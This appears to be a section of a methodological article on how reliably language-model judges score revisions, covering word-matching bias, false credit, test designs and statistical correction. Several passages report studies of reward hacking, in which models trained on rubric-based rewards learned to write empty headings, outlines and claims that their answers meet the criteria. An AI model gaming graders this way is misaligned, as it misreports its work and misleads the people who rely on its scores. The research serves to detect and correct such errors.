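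## Whether judges credit revisions that repeat the critique's words

A judge may also accept a revision because it uses the critic's vocabulary. A judge that looks for the requested topic will find "placebo-controlled" in the drug-trial summary's empty heading, next to a word suggesting that a definition follows. A careful reader will notice that the explanation is missing.

### Repeating a request, claiming to have met it, and meeting it

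The writer could have responded to the request to explain "placebo-controlled" in several ways.

| What the writer adds | Repeats the critic's term? | Addresses the point? |
|---|---|---|
| The heading "What placebo-controlled means", with no text under it | Yes | No |
| "This summary explains every technical term clearly." | No | No |
| "Some patients took a dummy pill, so that researchers could see what the drug itself did." | No | Yes |
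| "The trial was placebo-controlled, meaning that some patients took a dummy pill for comparison." | Yes | Yes |

A researcher can hide a reviser's separate list of changes from raters, but can't hide the claim in the second row because it is part of the text they have to judge.

Most real fixes repeat some of the critic's words, since it is hard to give the number of patients without writing "patients". A judge that only matched words would therefore often be right, so high agreement with people wouldn't show that it had checked the substance. Testing for this requires revisions that repeat the words without fixing the problem, or fix it without repeating the words, as in the first and third rows.

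### No direct test on critiques and revisions

No published study seems to have varied how closely a revision echoes its critique while keeping the correct verdict the same. The closest work on real pairs of feedback and revision is by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Their judge agreed with people much better on planted faults than on real users' complaints, but neither result shows whether it was matching words between the critique and the revision.

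For the planted faults, the judge compared each revision with feedback that explained the fix. If the fault was an instruction to import numpy where pandas was needed, the feedback would name pandas, and so would any successful revision. A judge that only matched words would then reach the same verdict as one that checked meaning. Real complaints often name the problem without the remedy, so word matching would fail more often, which fits the lower agreement. But such complaints are also vaguer and harder for people to judge, which could also explain the drop.

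Someone could test directly whether a judge relies on shared words by writing sets like the four additions in the table for a few hundred requests. A judge that does would accept too many empty headings that repeat the critic's term and reject too many explanations that avoid it. Including an unrelated empty heading, such as "What happened next", would show whether the judge was reacting to the words or to any new heading.

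### One added sentence in a search experiment

The closest controlled experiment comes from the study of search results by Yu and colleagues. Each of their four small judges labelled how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 (not relevant) through 1 (related) and 2 (highly relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The researchers took passages that both people and the judge had labelled 0, put one new sentence at the start and asked for a new label. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used these sentences:

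| Added sentence | Example | Closest match in the drug-trial summary |
|---|---|---|
| An answer without the query's words | "These orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size all their lives | The sentence about the dummy pill |
| The query's words without an answer | The terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | A passing mention of "placebo-controlled" |
| The query itself | "do goldfish grow" | The empty heading |

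Yu and colleagues chart the new labels and describe them without percentages. When the sentence answered the query in other words, most of the models gave mainly 1s and 2s and rarely a 3. When it contained the query's words but no answer, Gemma 3 4B gave labels similar to those for real answers, while Qwen3 8B mostly stayed at 0. When the sentence was the query itself, Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral 7B and Qwen were fairly resistant. The paper's text doesn't separately describe the labels from the fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B.

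Gemma therefore seems to have rated passages that repeated the question above passages that answered it. Yu and colleagues conclude that repeating the full query can override a judge's reading of the meaning "in most cases". Their description doesn't support a claim that strong, since at least two of the four models mostly resisted.

Their other conclusion, that judges undervalue an answer in different words, is also less well supported than it seems. Only the opening sentence of each passage answered the query, so a 2 may have been a fair label. "Orange cyprinids" is a much stranger paraphrase than most writers would choose, and a small model may not recognise that it means goldfish. Most importantly, no version contained both the answer and the query's words, so the experiment can't show how much the missing words lowered the labels.

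These judges also overrated many ordinary passages. The table gives each judge's results on two collections of passages, from 2019 and 2020. "Too generous" means the judge's label was higher than the human's.

| Judge | Too generous, two labels | Too generous, four labels | Kappa, two labels | Kappa, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 38%, 45% | 62%, 67% | 0.25, 0.16 | 0.11, 0.09 |
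| Llama 3.2 3B | 19%, 19% | 50%, 51% | 0.30, 0.27 | 0.16, 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 22%, 22% | 54%, 55% | 0.37, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21%, 23% | 47%, 45% | 0.42, 0.34 | 0.22, 0.24 |

The judges agreed poorly with people when there were two labels and even less when there were four. Some of that drop is expected with more labels. But Gemma, the judge most misled by the repeated query, also had the lowest kappa in every column, so judges that are more easily misled by shared words may also be worse judges in general.

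The judges were no less confident when they made these errors. On the 2019 passages, Gemma assigned its chosen label an average probability of 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. A person who reviewed only the low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss most of the false credit.

### How far this carries over to critiques

The effect may well be weaker when a judge scores a point from a critique. The search task gives some credit for topic alone, since a passage that only mentions the query's subject can reasonably count as "related". But when a critique asks for an explanation, adding a heading earns no credit. The experiment's models are also far smaller than the judges most researchers would now use.

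Other differences make the revision task harder. The repeated query should have been easy to dismiss because the passage below it was about something else. The text around the empty heading, a summary of a placebo-controlled trial, is about the right subject, so a judge can think it contains an explanation when it doesn't.

There is also evidence that some judges barely respond to a criterion's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the similarly titled 2023 paper on padded answers) used a model to reverse the meaning of the grading criterion in 1,000 health conversations while keeping the answer the same. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

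A judge that matched words would tend to give the same verdict on a criterion and its reversal, because the two share most of their words. But some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "recommends against seeing a doctor", so these figures probably overstate the effect.

### False credit when models train on checklists

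Better evidence about stronger judges comes from training. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge marks them against a checklist, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge credits something by mistake, the model will produce more of it, so judging errors that are rare on ordinary answers can become common.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

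| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weaker judge, most of the model's apparent improvement by the end was false credit. The stronger judge greatly reduced false credit but didn't eliminate it. Some of the remaining 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes, since GPT-OSS-120B and the panel's members matched human experts about equally well on a separate set of answers (each had a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100).

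On the same set, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medical answers and 74.5 on science, four to six points lower. But in training it gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B. A small gap in accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore become a large one when a model has many chances to find the judge's errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 false credits by cause. In 21.1% of them, the judge credited an answer for matching the broad topic, the error that an empty heading is likely to cause. In 17.9%, the judge inferred a statement that wasn't in the answer, and in 16.6% it accepted a claim without the reason or contrast that the criterion required. In about 8%, it accepted a related but different concept.

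The largest group, 36.0%, came from criteria with several parts, where the answer met only some of them. These errors occurred even though the judge was instructed to answer "no" if any part was missing. The mix of causes was nearly the same for both judges, which suggests that a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes but of much the same kinds. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a similar example from GPT-5.4. The criterion required merging repetitive tests, and the judge accepted the work because some were merged.

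In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then regraded the models' answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the training judge's rose.

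Almost all of the training judge's errors were in crediting criteria that the stronger judge rejected. Late in training, it did this for about 40% of all medical criteria and 37% of all science criteria. The reverse error, rejecting criteria that the stronger judge accepted, never exceeded 3.1%. By then the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but had little content. The empty heading in the drug-trial summary is a small example of the same problem.

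These rates don't predict how often a judge will wrongly credit an ordinary revision, because a person who revises a text once hasn't had thousands of attempts to please the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria by the panel's standard. The risk is greater when a model revises in response to a judge's critique and a similar judge then scores the result. Kumar and colleagues used a program to score such revisions because any mistake the two judges shared would have counted as an improvement.

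### Claims that the work is complete

Training can also teach a model to write claims about its answer instead of content. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *OPD Before RL*. They first trained a model to imitate answers written to score well on a checklist, then trained it further on verdicts from Qwen3-32B. After 600 steps, a search for certain words and phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for mentioning the grading criteria or calling the answer correct, complete or well organised.

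Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, one model wrote that its answer presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. Another model, trained differently, supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648 out of 1. In a separate run, the model wrote outlines instead of such claims. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Discuss the performance implications" without discussing them, and received 30 points out of 30.

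The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, using a new prompt with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that supported each criterion about content. Afterwards, they removed credit wherever the judge gave no quotation or quoted only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Scoring of 4,096 answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original verdicts | 0.830 |
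| After regrading with the new prompt | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Nearly all of the drop came from the new prompt. Rejecting bare headings and similar quotations removed only another 0.018, because the judge seldom offered a heading as evidence once it had to ignore claims and find support. This small second drop doesn't show that asking for quotations is useless, since the new prompt already required them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning to ignore claims from the effect of having to quote.

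It also doesn't show how many sound verdicts the new prompt overturned. For the model trained differently, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and the rest kept their original scores. The small drop in that model's average after regrading, from 0.894 to 0.889, therefore doesn't establish that the new prompt wouldn't wrongly lower the scores of honest answers.

For their final comparisons, Wang and colleagues gave another judge, GPT-4o-mini, a list of shortcuts to disregard, including repeating a criterion's words without the explanation, calculation or evidence it requires. To protect good work, they also told the judge not to penalise ordinary headings or discount real evidence because of a boastful sentence elsewhere. Both kinds of instruction would suit the scoring of revisions, where a writer may add a heading and a proper explanation under it.

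Rewarding such claims in training can make a model's answers worse. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score when an answer contained self-praise or, in other runs, certain words. The model learned to exploit both bonuses. On a test of health questions, it scored 42.8 before training. After training, it scored 47.4 with no bonus, 44.4 with the word bonus and 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. The researchers added the bias themselves, so these results don't measure how common it is.

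### What a stronger judge can't fix

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse text if the checklist omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The panel of three judge models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical questions when using the checklist, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of them when judging overall quality without it.

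The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The checklist had encouraged this, since 90.2% of its weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

A list of points from a critique has a similar gap, because critics ask for what is missing and rarely say not to add anything false. This matters when someone uses the adherence score to train a model or choose the better revision, and a more capable judge won't help.

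### Rejecting a valid paraphrase

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and require the critique's exact words. It might reject the sentence about the dummy pill for lacking the term "placebo-controlled", even though readers would learn from it what the critic wanted them to know.

Some prompts tell judges to accept only listed wordings. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what language models know about teaching children to read, has three judges vote on short answers. The judges may ignore differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, but must never accept a synonym. During development, the researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. Voting doesn't correct this error, because all three judges follow the same rule. The rule works only if someone has listed every acceptable wording,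 which is feasible for a one-word answer but hardly feasible for an explanation in a revised text.

*QUBRIC*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), takes the other approach. Its grading prompt tells the judge to "Score CONCEPTS, not exact terms" and gives an example in which "SA/V ratio" counts as "surface-area-to-volume ratio". To keep the judge from becoming too generous, the prompt adds that the text must state or directly imply the concept, and that the judge must not fill gaps itself. This would rule out the empty heading, because only a reader who already knows the term could supply the explanation.

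The paper doesn't compare this prompt with and without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. It does compare five judges with people on 100 verdicts, and the judges erred in very different directions.

| Judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 18 |

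Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong rejections involved a paraphrase, and the people could see the judges' verdicts and reasons before deciding, which may have influenced them. Still, the pattern is too lopsided to be noise. A warning against empty headings would address the main weakness of DeepSeek-V3.1 but could make Claude Sonnet 4.6 reject even more valid revisions. A prompt for scoring revisions should therefore guard against both errors, for example:

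> Accept any wording that gives the reader what the point asks for. Do not accept a heading, a repetition of the request or a claim that the text now meets it, unless the text also supplies the content. If the critic asked for a particular word or phrase, check for that exact wording.

The last sentence covers requests for specific wording. If a critic asks for the drug's generic name, "the new tablet" is not a valid paraphrase.

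## Testing a judge and correcting its scores

Published accuracy figures come from other writers and other critiques, so anyone about to rely on a judge should test it on the material it will score. The tests need a sample of human verdicts, a set of altered revisions and some repeat runs. The human verdicts also make it possible to correct the judge's average score.

### Labelling a sample by hand

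People should label a random sample of the points that the judge will score, without seeing its verdicts. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly addressed points that it marks "yes", and its specificity, the share of truly unaddressed points that it marks "no". Both rates require two-way labels, so a researcher who reports the strict share should count every "partly" as a "no", whether it came from a person or the judge.

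Unaddressed points are usually scarce, so they determine how large the sample must be. If writers addressed 70% of points, finding 40 unaddressed ones takes about 133 labels. If they addressed 90%, it takes about 400.

Oversampling the points that the judge rejected can save work in labelling, but it makes the judge's specificity look higher than it is. Suppose the judge's true sensitivity is 0.97 and specificity is 0.70, and writers addressed 70% of points. A researcher labels 100 points that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected. On average, 12 of the accepted points and 91 of the rejected ones will be unaddressed, so specificity appears to be 91 / 103, or 0.88. The judge accepts about 3.3 times as many points as it rejects, so giving each accepted point 3.3 times the weight of a rejected one brings the estimate back to 0.70.

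### Altered revisions with a known verdict

A random sample may contain few of the cases that mislead judges, such as empty headings. The researcher can create them by altering revisions that people have already labelled. For the request to say who paid for the drug trial, the alterations could be:

| Alteration | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Pad the revision with sentences that repeat what it already says | Same as before |
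| Reword the revision without changing its content | Same as before |
| Add the heading "Who paid for this trial" to a revision that doesn't name the funder | Still no |
| Delete the sentence that names the funder | Changes from yes to no |

Whether an alteration is harmless depends on the critic's request. Padding the opening changes the correct verdict if the critic wanted a shorter opening, and making the wording more formal can change the verdict if the critic complained about tone.

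A judge has to pass both kinds of test, because one that always answers "yes" is never misled by padding. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When the researchers set the judges to be steady, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Judges were better at noticing when an edit extended a claim to more situations than when it removed a hedge or added emphasis. Deleting a funder's name is easier to notice than deleting "may", so the 31.9% doesn't predict how judges will do on ordinary critiques. But the result suggests that a test should undo some fixes to tone as well as some added facts.

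A model can write the altered copies. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes prompts for making a text about 50% longer, or more polished, while keeping its facts and conclusions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the RAND Corporation that writes altered texts, repeats runs and lets a person accept, edit or reject each text.

That human check matters most for alterations meant to change the verdict. Dev and colleagues had a model insert violations into 16 records of AI agents at work, and human reviewers had to edit 14 of them. The reviewers edited only two of the 16 records that the model had changed to comply with the rules. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then recognised 15 of the 16 compliant records but only 11 of the 16 violations, though the samples are small.

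### Taking the revision away

A judge may also guess a verdict from the wording of a point. Most writers would probably meet a request like "Give the number of patients", so a judge could lean towards "yes" before reading the revision. The September 2026 study *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested for this by training small classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the grading criteria alone, without the answers. After adjustment for unequal numbers of passes and fails, the classifiers scored above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8.

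This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some requests are easier to meet, so their wording would help to predict human verdicts too. A second experiment in the same study tested the judge more directly. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it, and the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. However, some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is small by current standards.

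Anyone with a labelled sample can run a simpler version. The judge receives each point without a revision and has to guess "yes" or "no". The researcher then takes the points that people marked as unaddressed and compares the judge's normal verdicts on them:

| Judge's guess without the revision | Unaddressed points | Wrongly accepted after reading the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 24 (40%) |
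| No | 40 | 6 (15%) |

With these invented numbers, the judge accepts unmet requests far more often when they sound easy. All 100 points have the same right verdict, so a difference in how often writers succeed can't explain the gap. Writers might still make more half-finished attempts at points that sound easy, and those attempts are harder to judge. Replacing the revision with an unrelated text avoids that problem, because the right verdict on a request for new content is then always "no".

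### Repeat runs, option order and scale direction

Repeat runs on identical input should come before any test of the prompt's format, because a judge whose scores vary between those runs will also seem sensitive to any other change being tested. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses ten identical runs as the baseline for its other tests.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* how much the baseline matters. They reversed the numbers on a scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. Two judges looked equally good on a set of news summaries until the researchers compared the results with repeat runs.

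| Judge | Same score after reversing the scale | Same score on a repeat run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | 97.7% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 86.2% | 4.2 points |

GPT-5.4 was simply less consistent, while Gemma's scores were affected by the numbers themselves. Across seven judges and five sets of texts, reversal lowered agreement by more than two points beyond the baseline in 30 of 35 cases. Averaging the scores from both directions makes the result less dependent on either one but requires a second run.

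The order of the answer options also affects a judge's scores, and the effect differs between models. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated five options so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, whereas GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions nearly equally often. The bias also occurred with only two options, so a yes/no scale doesn't avoid it.

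Averaging the scores from three random orders gave about two-thirds of the possible gain, and averaging five gave 85%. Averaging clearly improved agreement with people only for judges with a strong preference. For verdicts of yes, partly and no, a majority vote across three orders should therefore be enough, and a judge that passes the test can keep a single order. When one prompt covers several points, the researcher should shuffle those too, because Xu and colleagues found that the order of the criteria also shifts scores.

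Relabelling the options can have a similar effect. In Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the set of texts. Those percentages include any scores that would also have changed in an identical rerun.

Very small effects will be statistically significant in a large enough test, so it helps to decide beforehand how large an effect must be to matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls an effect a bias only if it changes at least five verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The median judge from 2026 changed an average of 9.7 in 100 across the paper's twelve tests, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily a steadier judge.

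### Correcting the average score

Once sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra corrects the judge's score. The judge says "yes" to addressed points that it recognises and to unaddressed points that it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

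With a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.70, an observed rate of 0.77 is corrected to (0.77 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.47 / 0.67, or 0.70. The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it using the false positive rate (1 − specificity) and notes that it works only for a judge that does better than guessing.

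By the same equation, this judge's raw score is too high whenever writers addressed fewer than about 91% of points. The raw score also understates real differences, because a true improvement of ten percentage points raises it by only 6.7.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that covers every source of error. Leaving out small adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate *t* is:

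[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) / *m*₀ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) / *m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate on *n* judged points, *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of unaddressed and addressed points in the labelled sample. For the judge above, with 133 labels and 1,000 judged points, the 95% margins are:

| Source of uncertainty | Margin on the corrected rate |
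|---|---|
| Specificity, from 40 unaddressed points | ±6.4 percentage points |
| Sensitivity, from 93 addressed points | ±3.6 |
| Observed rate, from 1,000 judged points | ±3.9 |
| All three together | ±8.3 |

The margins assume independent points, so a researcher with several points per critique should resample whole critiques instead.

The 133 human labels alone would estimate the true rate to within ±7.8 points, slightly better than the corrected score. Even with unlimited judged points, the correction would reach only ±7.3. Lee and colleagues find that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the judge to be worth using, and even then it helps only when the true rate is near 50%. At 0.95 each, the judge would roughly halve the margin of error in this example. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers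 was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set.

A better mix of labels helps a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten points of each kind as a pilot, then choosing the ratio of unaddressed to addressed points by this rule:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1 / *p* − 1) × √[(1 − *Sp*) / (1 − *Se*)]

For this judge, the ratio is 0.94, so the two groups should be about the same size. With 133 labels and unlimited judged points, the margin would fall from ±7.3 to about ±6.5.

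The correction still works if the share of points addressed differs between the new material and the labelled sample, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. A common alternative, subtracting the average difference between the judge's scores and people's, is inaccurate when that share changes. If half the points in the labelled sample were addressed, this judge would score the sample 0.635 instead of 0.50. Subtracting the excess of 0.135 from 0.77 gives about 0.63, which is 0.07 too low.

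Correcting the average can't show which verdicts are wrong, so it can't fix the score of a single revision and shouldn't be used to decide whether one writer passes.

### Why every system needs its own error rates

Suppose two writing models each address 70% of a critique's points. The second often repeats the critique's words, which lowers the judge's specificity on its revisions to 0.50.

| | First model | Second model |
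|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Judge's raw score | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Corrected with the first model's error rates | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second model looks six points better on the raw scores, and applying the same correction to both models widens this false gap to nine points. The formula divides by 0.67 here, which enlarges any difference it doesn't remove, and a worse judge would make the divisor smaller and the false gap larger.

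Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared correction strengthened the wrong conclusion. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
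| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts them using the judge's scores, giving those scores less weight when the judge is poor. It identified the right winner but estimated a lead three times too large. This is an extreme case, because the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly. It estimated a deficit of 8.9 points when the true difference was 0.3. The lack of a significant difference in error rates is therefore weak grounds for using the same correction for both models.

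Estimating separate rates for each writing model takes many labels. With 40 unaddressed points from each of the two models above, uncertainty about specificity alone would put a margin of about ±12 percentage points on the difference between them. A researcher who can't get more labels should report that the comparison is inconclusive.

Error rates can also vary within one system, for example between long and short revisions. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a correction for judges that choose between two answers. The correction aims to make their confidence match human preferences within every group that might trigger a bias. Using it on revisions would require enough labelled points in each group.

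### Whether a judge may replace a rater

A judge with known errors may still be as good as another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide, the Alt-Test, which needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, compare how well that rater and the judge agree with the remaining raters.
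2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin, which reflects the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

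Suppose the judge agrees with the other raters better than the first rater does on 8 of 100 points, worse on 6 and equally well on 86. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.94 and the first rater's is 0.92. With a margin of 0.10, the judge wins comfortably.

A judge that always says "yes" can pass the basic version when most points were addressed. Suppose three raters are each right 95% of the time and writers addressed 90% of points. The judge would do better than a typical rater on about 4% of points and worse on about 9%. With 100 points and a margin of 0.15, it would probably pass. Most studies of revisions will need the adjustment for unbalanced labels that Calderon and colleagues describe.

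A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), handles this case better. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human verdicts each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. For the judge that always answers "yes", alpha would fall from about 0.61 to 0.26, far more than the 0.04 drop allowed. The test also works when different people rated different items, and about 100 items are often enough. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.

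Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, tested in two ways whether Gemini 2.0 Flash could sort teachers' comments by subject. The model passed the Alt-Test on 100 comments, and they then confirmed on 400 others that its labels led to the same conclusions as human labels. The second check is worth the extra labeling because a judge can pass the Alt-Test and still make errors that bias a particular comparison.

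Both tests measure agreement with people, so neither can detect a mistake that the judge shares with all the raters.

### What several judges add

A majority vote among several judges helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having judges choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. They converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges, using the formula given earlier for points from the same critique.

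| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each | 0.63 | 3.8 | 0.603 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.933 |
| Six leading models | 0.89 | 1.9 | 0.900 |
| The six leading models and five small ones | 0.78 | 3.8 | 0.915 |

The three leading models come from different companies, but they share so many errors that using all three provides little more information than using one. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent, but the results were no better than the best trio's, so accuracy mattered more than variety in this comparison.

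Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result when nine judges from seven model families classified whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 67.5% for the average one. A panel therefore gives some protection against picking a poor judge, but testing the judges on a labelled sample would identify the best one, which would cost less to run than the panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those items were ambiguous, since the reference answer was the majority choice of 100 people, who often disagreed.

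Asking the same model again adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in panels of Qwen3 judges.

The error that matters most here is accepting work that wasn't done, and voting is weakest against it. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) finds that majority voting doesn't fix judges' tendency to miss bad answers. Letting a minority of "no" votes override the rest worked better, but was limited by how rarely the judges objected. For revisions, a split vote is probably most useful as a signal that a person should check that point of the critique.

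Extra votes also don't enlarge the sample. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers with two tests, one that counted every vote as separate evidence and one that counted each item once. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only in the first test.

### Which points should still go to people

People should decide any point where the judge's verdict changes when it is rerun or the options are reordered, where several judges disagree, or where the quotation doesn't support the verdict. They should also decide the kinds of request on which the judge had low specificity in the labelled sample, which will often be requests about tone or explanation.

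Writers have every reason to contest a wrong "no" but hardly any to report a wrong "yes", so their complaints will draw attention to rejected points even when most of the judge's errors are wrong acceptances. In the earlier example of 1,000 points, the judge accepts 769, of which 90 are unaddressed, and rejects 231, of which 21 are addressed. It is therefore necessary to check a random sample of accepted points, including those on which the judge seems certain.

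When the result affects someone's grade or job, a person should read the whole revision. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews methods for grading law exams and concludes that the evidence supports using model judges for practice feedback and benchmarks, but only as assistants when credit is at stake. German law requires examiners to read and evaluate each script themselves, and under European data protection law, an examiner who simply adopts a model's grade risks making an unlawful automated decision. Whether examiners would catch a model's confident mistakes remains untested, so they should probably reach their own verdict before seeing the model's.

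Once people have overturned some of the judge's verdicts, the judge's error rates no longer describe the final set of verdicts. The researcher should either apply the correction to the judge's original verdicts or measure the error rates of the whole procedure, including the human review.
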